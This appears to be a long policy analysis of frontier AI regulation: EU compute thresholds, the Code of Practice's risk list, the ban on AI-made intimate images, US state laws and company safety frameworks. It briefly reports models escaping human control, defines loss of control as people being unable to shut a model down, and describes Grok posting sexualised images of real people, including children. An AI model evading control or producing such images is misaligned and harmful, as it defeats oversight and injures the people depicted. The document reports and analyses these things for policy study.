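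The study therefore puts more weight on regular updates, and proposes reviewing the threshold twice a year. Each review would cover how many models the threshold catches, how much recent models have improved, and what is known about training efficiency. Elsewhere the study leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster and build up knowledge. Companies could exploit either approach, by timing their projects around scheduled reviews or by selectively disclosing information to influence a continuous assessment.

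Neither approach fits the legal procedure very well. A delegated act that takes at least four months from draft to effect would use up most of a six-month cycle, and at recent growth rates the largest training runs would grow by about 60% in those four months. The study suggests that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, which would at least give developers some warning.

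How developers count the computation also matters. The study's preferred method multiplies the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days. The main alternative, which uses the model's parameters and training tokens, can give a figure between half and twice as large, so the choice of method can determine whether a borderline model crosses the threshold.

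Changing how computation is counted can change which models exceed the threshold, even if the threshold itself stays the same. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 10²⁶, but Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, which gives 10²⁵. They admit that developers could use such a rule to hide computation, though they saw no evidence of this. The Commission can settle such details in guidelines, which Parliament and the Council cannot veto.

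According to the study, science alone can't easily determine which models the threshold should cover, the link between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood, and the recommendation would probably have been different a year earlier. The 10²⁶ threshold follows from the policy goal of a short list of leading models and from an assumption about how many evaluations the regulator can handle.

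### Counting users

Röttger and colleagues describe a danger that doesn't require a very capable model. A chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias does little harm to one user, but the same bias repeated across millions of conversations could shift public opinion. They think such harms are less severe than those people fear from the most capable models, but are almost certainly happening already.

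The proposal defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, excluding those who only read its output. Companies that offer models to users would report each month how many people had sent a given model more than a minimum number of requests. Companies with few users would be exempt. The regulator would add up the reports for each model and treat reach as a relevant factor if the total exceeded a threshold, probably in the millions of users. The proposal rejects surveys, because people rarely know which version of a model they are using, and public figures such as download counts, because these don't measure use.

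Some double counting is unavoidable. A developer who buys access to a model may also pass it on to thousands of customers whom the original provider can't see, so the proposal has the developer report its own users. The study doesn't settle whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand such reports.

The study suggests collecting data for several months before fixing a threshold, since hardly anyone outside the companies knows how many people in the EU use each model. The negotiators of 2023 set the threshold first, writing a figure of 10,000 business users into the law. The study also concedes that a criterion based on reach would cover more companies and stretch the regulator's expertise, and that it would be politically contentious because it would mean judging bias.

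### What the scientific panel can and can't do

The Act provides for a scientific panel to advise on such questions, but the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026, nearly a year after the first duties for model providers took effect. The panel has 60 members, the maximum that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows. The Commission selects them from a pool of applicants, and they serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country in that group may have more than three members.

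Panel members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family. The rules don't exclude people who have already taken a position on the threshold, and it would be hard to find 60 qualified experts if they did. Bengio is a member, as is Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the research centre's study on measuring capabilities with benchmarks. That study (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*) proposes updates every six months.

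The panel's main formal power is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A majority of the panel's 60 members, at least 31, must support an alert. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to pursue or close it. The panel can also request information from a company if a third of its members agree, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

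The scientific panel can't designate a model or change the compute threshold. According to the European Commission, it advises on how to classify models, so it could publish an opinion on the threshold, but Article 51(3) doesn't require the Commission to ask for one. In that respect the panel has less influence than Britain's drug advisers, whom ministers must consult before changing the list of controlled drugs.

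Recent events have given the panel more urgent work. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control, and members then contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members heard about the AI Office's first enforcement actions and planned work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its list of topics includes neither the compute threshold nor the designation of any particular model.

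### Should the threshold go up?

The best argument for a higher threshold is that the Act's upper tier is supposed to cover models that match the most advanced ones. GPT-4 once met that standard, but training a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer enough to show that it does. Every extra model in the tier also takes up some of the regulator's time. A threshold of 10²⁶ would very probably still cover the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies to which the AI Office sent its questions about loss of control.

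There is also a commercial argument for raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Mistral Large 2 about 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the higher threshold would exempt both, along with any successors below it. The duties to test, report and secure a model are a heavier burden for a company of Mistral's size than for Google. That is a fair reason to ask whether each duty is worth its cost, but it has no bearing on whether the models are safe.

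Other critics object to relying on a single number. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that one-dimensional compute thresholds abandon the AI Act's original technological neutrality. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts computation as an imperfect proxy for now but calls for an optional alternative based on capabilities.

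One argument against raising the threshold is that training has become more efficient, so a developer who uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today should get a more capable model than GPT-4, which legislators in 2023 considered worth testing. Developers have also found ways to improve models that add little to training compute, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Although Erben and colleagues think the older models are probably harmless, they cite no tests of the models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP that would show this. If they are wrong about one of them, the Commission would have to find and designate that model.

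On balance, the evidence supports a higher threshold, provided that the Commission is willing to designate exceptions below it. The case for 10²⁶ specifically is much weaker, because the study's own methods give different figures. A rise would not by itself show that France and Germany had got their way, because independent experts also recommended one. The Commission's reasons would be better evidence, especially whether they address improvements in algorithms, which Article 51(3) names and which are a reason to lower the threshold.

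## Which risks the EU's Code of Practice made mandatory, and how AI-made intimate images came to be banned

The EU uses a compute threshold to decide which general-purpose models it presumes to carry systemic risk. Developers learn which dangers to look for mostly from a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between late 2024 and July 2025. The first two drafts required companies to assess large-scale discrimination, and the third made this optional. No draft's mandatory list included sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. A year after the final Code appeared, however, the EU banned, in defined cases, AI systems that produce such images.

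### Who wrote the Code

The AI Act requires providers in the systemic-risk tier to assess and reduce systemic risks, but its articles don't list them. The Code describes one way to meet that duty while European standards bodies work on formal standards. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from the European Policy Centre think tank, reports that the AI Office announced a one-year grace period for signatories' new models and a more lenient approach to fines.

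The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, looking for expertise, independence (including no financial interests) and a mix of countries and genders. Nine of them, including Bengio, drafted the safety and security chapter, which contains the list of risks.

Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others took part. The opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had only from 19 December 2024 to 15 January 2025 to comment on the second draft. The chairs also met national governments and members of the European Parliament, and held separate workshops for model providers.

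Participants could comment but had no vote. The chairs settled the text, and the AI Office and the AI Board then had to judge whether it was adequate. Torchio and Goodger point out that no EU law governs how to draft a code of practice, although a 2012 regulation covers the drafting of technical standards. The Commission therefore had a lot of discretion over the process, including who met the drafters and how often.

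### What a place on the mandatory list adds

The final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to identify four "specified" risks, whatever it thinks of its own model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the chapter the same way. For each risk, the company must then work out scenarios in which harm could happen, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company can't release the model until it has reduced the risk.

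To decide what is acceptable, the company must define measurable tiers of capability for each specified risk, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. In the top tier of the third draft's example for cyberattacks, a model could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The example only illustrated the format, and companies write their own tiers.

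The company must first decide whether any other risk is systemic. It compiles a list of candidates, drawing on examples in the Code, and checks them against three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The company drops any candidate that lacks one of these. It must also analyse those that remain, but can use another test of acceptability if capability tiers don't suit the risk.

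Someone therefore has to nominate an optional risk, just as someone has to nominate a chemical for the EU's candidate list. Governments nominate chemicals, and they may hesitate to name one that their own companies make. Under the Code, the company whose product would be tested nominates the risk. It must take account of outside information, including anything the AI Office or the scientific panel has told it, but it makes the first judgement itself.

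### Four versions of the list

The table compares the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
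| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory, under its old name | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory, including disinformation | Mandatory if large-scale and harmful | Mandatory, with a focus on individual decisions | Mandatory, with a focus on large populations and powerful people |
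| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Optional, as an example to draw on |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | "Additional" risk that companies had to consider | Optional | Optional, as an example to draw on |
| Privacy | Optional | "Additional" risk that companies had to consider | Optional | Optional, as an example to draw on |

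The final list has four entries:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: help with such "attacks or accidents", including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- Loss of control: the danger that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence: risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems".
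- Harmful manipulation: risks from "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The biggest change came in the March 2025 draft, which removed discrimination from the mandatory list. It also weakened companies' duties for risks outside that list. The December draft had required companies to define an unacceptable level for every risk they identified. The March draft required this only for the four mandatory risks, because the drafters said such levels might not suit the others. The drafters also dropped the aim of a common scale across companies, because it conflicted with letting each company define its own tiers.

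Child abuse material and intimate images followed a different path. In the first draft, the drafters asked participants how the list should deal with them. In December they had companies "commit to considering" them, which was already a weak duty, and in March they weakened it further by moving both to "other types of risks for potential consideration".

The July text partly reversed the March changes. Companies "will draw upon" the optional examples when they compile their list of candidates, which is firmer than the March wording. The drafters also added public mental health and the concentration of power to the examples, and they added the capacity to cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights to the possible sources of risk. The four specified risks still form a separate list with stricter duties, so the final version still ranks risks in effect, although Torchio and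 Goodger welcome it for no longer doing so.

### The drafters' legal reason

In a note beneath the list, the chairs explained that they had narrowed it in March to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They thought some of the omitted risks were serious, but believed other rules would deal with them better, including the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, data-protection law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

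The Act's binding definition supports them well, because it covers only risks specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. Intimate images clearly have trouble meeting that test, since a small image generator can make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. An app called DeepNude was doing this in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Discrimination doesn't require an advanced model either, and more capable models aren't necessarily more biased.

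Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the other side. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper from the digital-rights group CDT, points out that the recital names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks of these models. The recital also mentions the spread of illegal content, which would cover child abuse material. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, so CDT's point doesn't settle the matter. But the drafters themselves cited the recital, which also names weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, as part of the basis for the four specified risks in the final Code.

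The December draft already used "specific to high-impact capabilities" as its first consideration for choosing risks, and it still listed discrimination. The definition in the Act hadn't changed by March, and the note cites no new finding about discrimination. The drafters must have read the same words more strictly, which they were entitled to do, but the legal test alone can't explain why they did so then.

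The argument that other laws would address the risks is also applied inconsistently. The AI Act bans AI systems that use certain manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the March draft even refers to the Commission's guidelines on that ban to explain what harmful manipulation means. Yet manipulation stayed on the mandatory list. If the ban didn't make testing models for manipulation redundant, it's not obvious why laws on data and platforms made testing them for discrimination redundant.

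The drafters might have done better to give a more practical reason. In December they had also asked whether a model provider could meaningfully assess a risk, and whether anyone had shown how. A provider can test whether its model helps someone write malicious code, but it's much harder to test whether a bank or an employer will use the model in a way that discriminates illegally, because much depends on the product the customer builds. In March the drafters removed these considerations, saying that they might change and could depend on the company. Readers could then no longer check the list against them.

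The mandatory list also does not follow the evidence of harm so far. The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio also chaired: "Several harms from general-purpose AI are already well established." The review's examples include intimate images, child abuse material, biased outputs and violations of privacy, all optional in the March draft. Loss of control, which was mandatory, was much more speculative in early 2025.

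This doesn't make the list unreasonable. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, and it would be odd to wait for a biological attack before testing whether models can help with one. Later events have made cyber offence and loss of control look less speculative. But the drafters chose risks based on how closely they were tied to the most advanced models and how severe they could become, so evidence that a harm was already common did little to get it listed.

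### Who pressed for what

Companies had better access to the drafters than campaigners did. Torchio and Goodger cite a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, which found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and to dedicated workshops. Experts from the working groups also described a distinct lack of transparency from the Commission in the final months, starting around the third draft. When that draft came out, the Commission announced additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models, but discrimination was already off the list.

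There was a good reason to meet the providers separately, since they would have to run the tests and knew things about their models that outsiders didn't. But people who comment in writing can't easily answer a claim made in a workshop they didn't attend.

Providers also had leverage that other participants lacked because they could refuse to sign. Torchio and Goodger report that industry, and foreign companies in particular, strongly opposed strict measures on copyright and risks and repeatedly threatened not to sign. One company's refusal affects only that company, whereas one country can block a listing for everyone under the Rotterdam Convention. But a voluntary code that all the leading developers rejected would have been of little use, so the drafters had to consider what those companies would accept. By September 2025, only one of the largest companies had refused to sign.

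Industry was divided, however. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face objected to the mandatory risks that remained, as it had with the first draft. It called the list a fundamental problem that would exclude smaller developers and researchers, and wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. The drafters still kept all four risks.

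The worry about small developers depends partly on how many of them the systemic-risk tier covers. The chairs said they wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, and they urged the Commission to keep the tier that small, including by updating the compute threshold. The final version of the chapter also lets smaller companies report in less detail.

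Campaigners protested mainly after the March draft. A *Joint Letter* (2025) to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, objected that addressing fundamental rights, child abuse material and intimate images had become voluntary. It argued that this made the Code a poor model for future standards, because the Code listed the rights only for information and did not indicate where an investigation should start. CAIDP, a policy centre that belonged to three of the four working groups, complained that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

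The letters correctly described the direction of the changes, although the Code had never required companies to assess intimate images. They may also have had some effect, since the firmer wording on examples and the new reference to fundamental rights were added in July, but discrimination did not return to the mandatory list.

Torchio and Goodger conclude that the drafters made significant concessions, especially in the last few months. They say, for example, that the final text removed whistleblower protection and the duty to assess whether a company's safety framework is adequate. Both examples are a little overstated, because these provisions were weakened or moved, which is a smaller concession than removing them. The separate promise not to retaliate against staff did disappear, but non-retaliation remains in the final Code as one item in a list about healthy risk culture. Companies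 must also still assess their frameworks at least once a year after a model's release.

Bargaining probably had some part in the removal of discrimination from the list in March, but the evidence is circumstantial. The timing, the providers' access and their threats not to sign all fit the view that they helped to shorten the list. The change could also have come from lawyers and drafters having three more months to read the definition closely. The drafters attribute many of their revisions to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders. The US government also tried to influence the Code, but the press reported its pressure in late April, too late to explain a draft from March.

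### From an optional risk to a ban

Events soon tested the drafters' confidence in other laws. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Grok posted sexualised images of women, and of some children, in public replies. Its developer, xAI, had signed the Code's safety chapter in summer 2025. That chapter listed such images only as an example for signatories to draw on, so xAI didn't have to set capability tiers for them. The Commission also had no power to fine model providers until August 2026.

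The Digital Services Act, one of the laws the drafters had pointed to, did apply, and the Commission opened an investigation of X under it in January 2026. But such an investigation begins after the images have spread. The Act also regulates platforms and other online intermediaries, so it is less useful against someone who sells a stand-alone tool for undressing people in photographs.

The Digital Omnibus, a bill already under negotiation, could close the gap. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, largely to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The original proposal contained no ban on AI-made intimate images. After the Grok scandal, Spain proposed adding one, and Ireland and Slovenia supported it.

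Finland and Belgium worried that arguing over a new prohibition would delay the Omnibus. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and if the argument had held up the bill past that date, companies would have faced the duties it was meant to postpone. The two countries' objection was about timing and did not address whether the images were harmful enough to ban.

Parliament wanted a ban too, and the EU adopted it in July 2026 as part of Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation prohibits AI systems that produce such material in defined cases, not every system that could. Some limit was unavoidable because almost any good image generator could produce a nude if someone removed its safeguards. A ban based on capability alone would have covered much of the market, including tools that artists and advertisers use every day.

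The Code lists the risks that developers of a few very large models are to assess, whereas the ban applies to AI systems however little computation went into training them. This partly supports the Code's drafters, who had argued that intimate images weren't specific to the most advanced models. A rule that covers small tools suits the problem better than a testing duty for a handful of companies. But the drafters had also expected existing rules to be enough, and legislators decided within 16 months that they weren't.

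### Evidence, scandal or package deal

New evidence explains the ban only in part. The harm was "already well established" when campaigners quoted the International AI Safety Report in spring 2025, and the first draft of the Code had included a question about how to address it in November 2024. The Commission still left it out of the Omnibus a year later. Grok then showed that a mainstream chatbot built into a social network could produce such images for anyone who asked and publish them immediately. That was relevant to how widely the harm could spread and whether companies' safeguards were adequate.

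Public attention explains the change better than new evidence does. Before the scandal, the calls for action came mostly from campaign groups writing to a commissioner. Within a few weeks, national governments with votes in the Council were also calling for it. Doing nothing had become much riskier politically, though the evidence had changed only slightly.

The ban moved quickly because Spain could attach its proposal to the Omnibus, a bill that most governments wanted to pass by August. The Commission can't add a prohibition to the AI Act by delegated act, and a separate bill would have had to start from the beginning. The August deadline gave opponents of the ban a reason to complain about delay, but it also made a long fight harder for them.

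Legislators who disliked giving companies more time may also have accepted the postponement in return for the ban, which they could present to voters as a new protection. The Finnish and Belgian worries are evidence against this, since they suggest that some governments saw the ban as a burden on the package that didn't clearly improve its chances. The Grok scandal is the most likely reason that the ban reached the agenda, and the Omnibus would probably have passed without a ban if the scandal hadn't happened. Including it in the Omnibus is the most likely reason that the ban became law within about six months, as Spain and its allies might otherwise still have been waiting for the Commission to propose one.

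A listing that follows a scandal can still be right. Germany nominated formamide after it was found in children's puzzle mats, and the chemical is toxic regardless of what prompted the nomination. But relying on scandals favours harms that are easy to see. An altered photograph shows an identifiable victim, and anyone can understand what happened. A job applicant whom a biased model has ranked below others may never find out.

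Discrimination began in a stronger position than AI-made intimate images but has fared worse since March 2025. It remains an optional example in the Code. The drafters removed it from the mandatory list partly because they thought the AI Act's rules on AI systems would deal with such risks better. The regulation that banned AI-made intimate images also postponed the part of those rules that covers high-risk systems.

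## California, New York and Illinois: laws that leave capability thresholds to the companies

The EU's Code of Practice names four dangers that every company in the top tier must look for, but lets each company write its own capability tiers. Laws in California, New York and Illinois divide the decisions in a similar way. Each law defines which developers it covers and what counts as a catastrophe. Each developer then decides how capable a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards, and publishes that threshold in a document usually called a framework.

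California's law lists expert-level help with making a biological weapon, but it doesn't specify how well a model must do on which test before its developer has to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one threshold at giving meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training, and a higher one at enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Other companies can set different thresholds, and OpenAI can change its own without a legislature's approval.

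### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first of these bills, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. An early version also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. Amendments removed this performance test and added a condition that training had cost more than $100 million, which helped small developers know that the bill didn't apply to them.

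SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon. It would also have required developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2026.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made many of them in August 2024. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

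Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. In his view, it could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

The objection was reasonable, but it's hard to reconcile with Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 exactly a year later. That law kept the figure of 10²⁶ and put most of its duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If he was mainly worried about dangerous models from small developers, SB 53 should have troubled him more than SB 1047. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. It was stricter in what it required of the developers it covered. SB 53 contains no ban on releasing a dangerous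 model and no compulsory audit.

### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves open

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment. The experts thought training computation was a useful threshold if combined with other measures, but they were doubtful about thresholds based on developer size. Wiener added duties for developers to SB 53 the following month. Legislators followed the experts closely on transparency but less closely on thresholds, since a revenue threshold is based on the developer's size.

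AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, shows how the definitions fit together. The count of 10²⁶ operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

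- expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The entry on cyberattacks appears to cover only attacks that a model carries out without human supervision. It would exclude an attack on a hospital network in which a criminal gang directed the model through every step. The list also omits manipulation, a mandatory risk category in the EU's Code.

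SB 53 excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. American officials made a similar argument about wide availability when they raised the export limits on supercomputers. California's exclusion is narrower, because a company can't use it by showing that a rival's model gives the same help.

Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their capability thresholds, and they must comply with it. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that violates its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

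The trade association TechNet opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, which cautions that some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of compliance with its own rules. The final law allows a similar substitution only for incident reporting, and only when the federal rules are at least as strict. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

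The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider the scientific literature and favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The Legislature then decides what to do. This review requirement is firmer than the EU's duty to update its threshold "when necessary", because it has a date. But the review doesn't cover the list of catastrophic harms, so the department doesn't have to consider whether manipulation belongs on the list or why the threshold is 50 people.

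### New York adopts California's wording

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also covered some smaller models made by distillation (transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one) if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation.

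Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that the bill's spending test would have covered companies with big training runs and no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. The bill would also have barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

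The bill then went to Governor Kathy Hochul. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that, according to two people who had seen Hochul's edits, she wanted to replace the entire text with California's. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year.

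The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They removed the ban on release and the clause on distillation. Removing the distillation clause matters because a distilled model can be very capable even if it took relatively little computation to make.

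New York kept some provisions of its own. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and requires them to describe their thresholds "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the large developers' expense, and it can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). From 2028 the office must report every year and recommend any updates to the Act. Those updates could include changes to the list of harms, which California's review does not cover.

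There was a decent case for using one text, since companies that sell the same model in both states would otherwise have to work with two definitions of a catastrophe. But that doesn't explain why the common text had to be the lighter one. California's was already law, which helped, and the companies preferred it. Copying it made New York's law stricter in one respect, because the threshold fell from 100 or more people killed or injured to more than 50. That change came with California's wording and wasn't prompted by a new finding about casualties either.

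### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says legislators modelled much of it on the California and New York laws, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* confirms that it uses the same revenue threshold. The table compares the three laws with the two earlier bills.

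| Bill | Developers with the main duties | Listed harms |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little oversight; comparably grave harms |
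| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, through weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with total computing costs above $100 million; some distilled models also counted | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage, through weapons or crimes by an unsupervised model |
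| New York RAISE Act, as amended, in force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315, in force in stages from January 2027 | Develops frontier models, with revenue above $500 million | The most severe harms, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |

Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party to check whether a large developer has complied with the law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the law's rules on what auditors may see and what must be made public. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted audits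 in California and New York too, but neither state kept the provision.

An auditor can determine whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. This is valuable because outsiders have had to take much of it on trust. Audits help less when a threshold is badly chosen, since a company can fully comply with a framework that requires little. Audits and fines may even encourage companies to make vaguer promises so that they have fewer commitments to break.

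### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google adds manipulation

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion among the dangers it tracked. The highest threshold for persuasion, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI rated several models, including GPT-4o, as medium risk for persuasion.

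In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers. The new version set criteria for listing, much as a chemicals treaty does. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new" (impossible on the same scale or at the same cost without advanced AI), and its harm must be either instantaneous or irreparable. OpenAI defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law sets a lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

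OpenAI said it removed persuasion because it didn't fit the criteria and because many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, which prohibit political manipulation, and by investigating misuse. It didn't explain which criterion persuasion failed to meet, and it cited no test of how persuasive its models were to support the decision.

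The criteria could justify removing persuasion, since it usually works gradually and it's difficult to trace thousands of deaths to a chatbot's arguments. But OpenAI also created a second list, of "research categories", for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because researchers can't study them fully without classified information. It put persuasion on neither list. thezvi found the explanation unconvincing and thought persuasion belonged at least among the research categories, which seems right, since that list was meant for dangers that don't meet the criteria.

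Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to test for it.

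That evidence is more relevant than what OpenAI offered, though research showing that a danger can be tested for doesn't show that any model is close to posing it. In July the EU's final Code had also made harmful manipulation a risk that signatories must assess, and both companies signed it. Google may have added the category partly because of the Code. OpenAI has to assess manipulation to meet its European obligations, whatever its Preparedness Framework tracks.

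The lists in these laws seem to have influenced OpenAI's documents as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This is almost exactly the wording of the California and New York laws.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In February 2026, Anthropic revised what should happen when a model reaches a threshold. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training or hold a model back if its safeguards fell behind the model's abilities. Anthropic no longer promises to stop on its own in every such case. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

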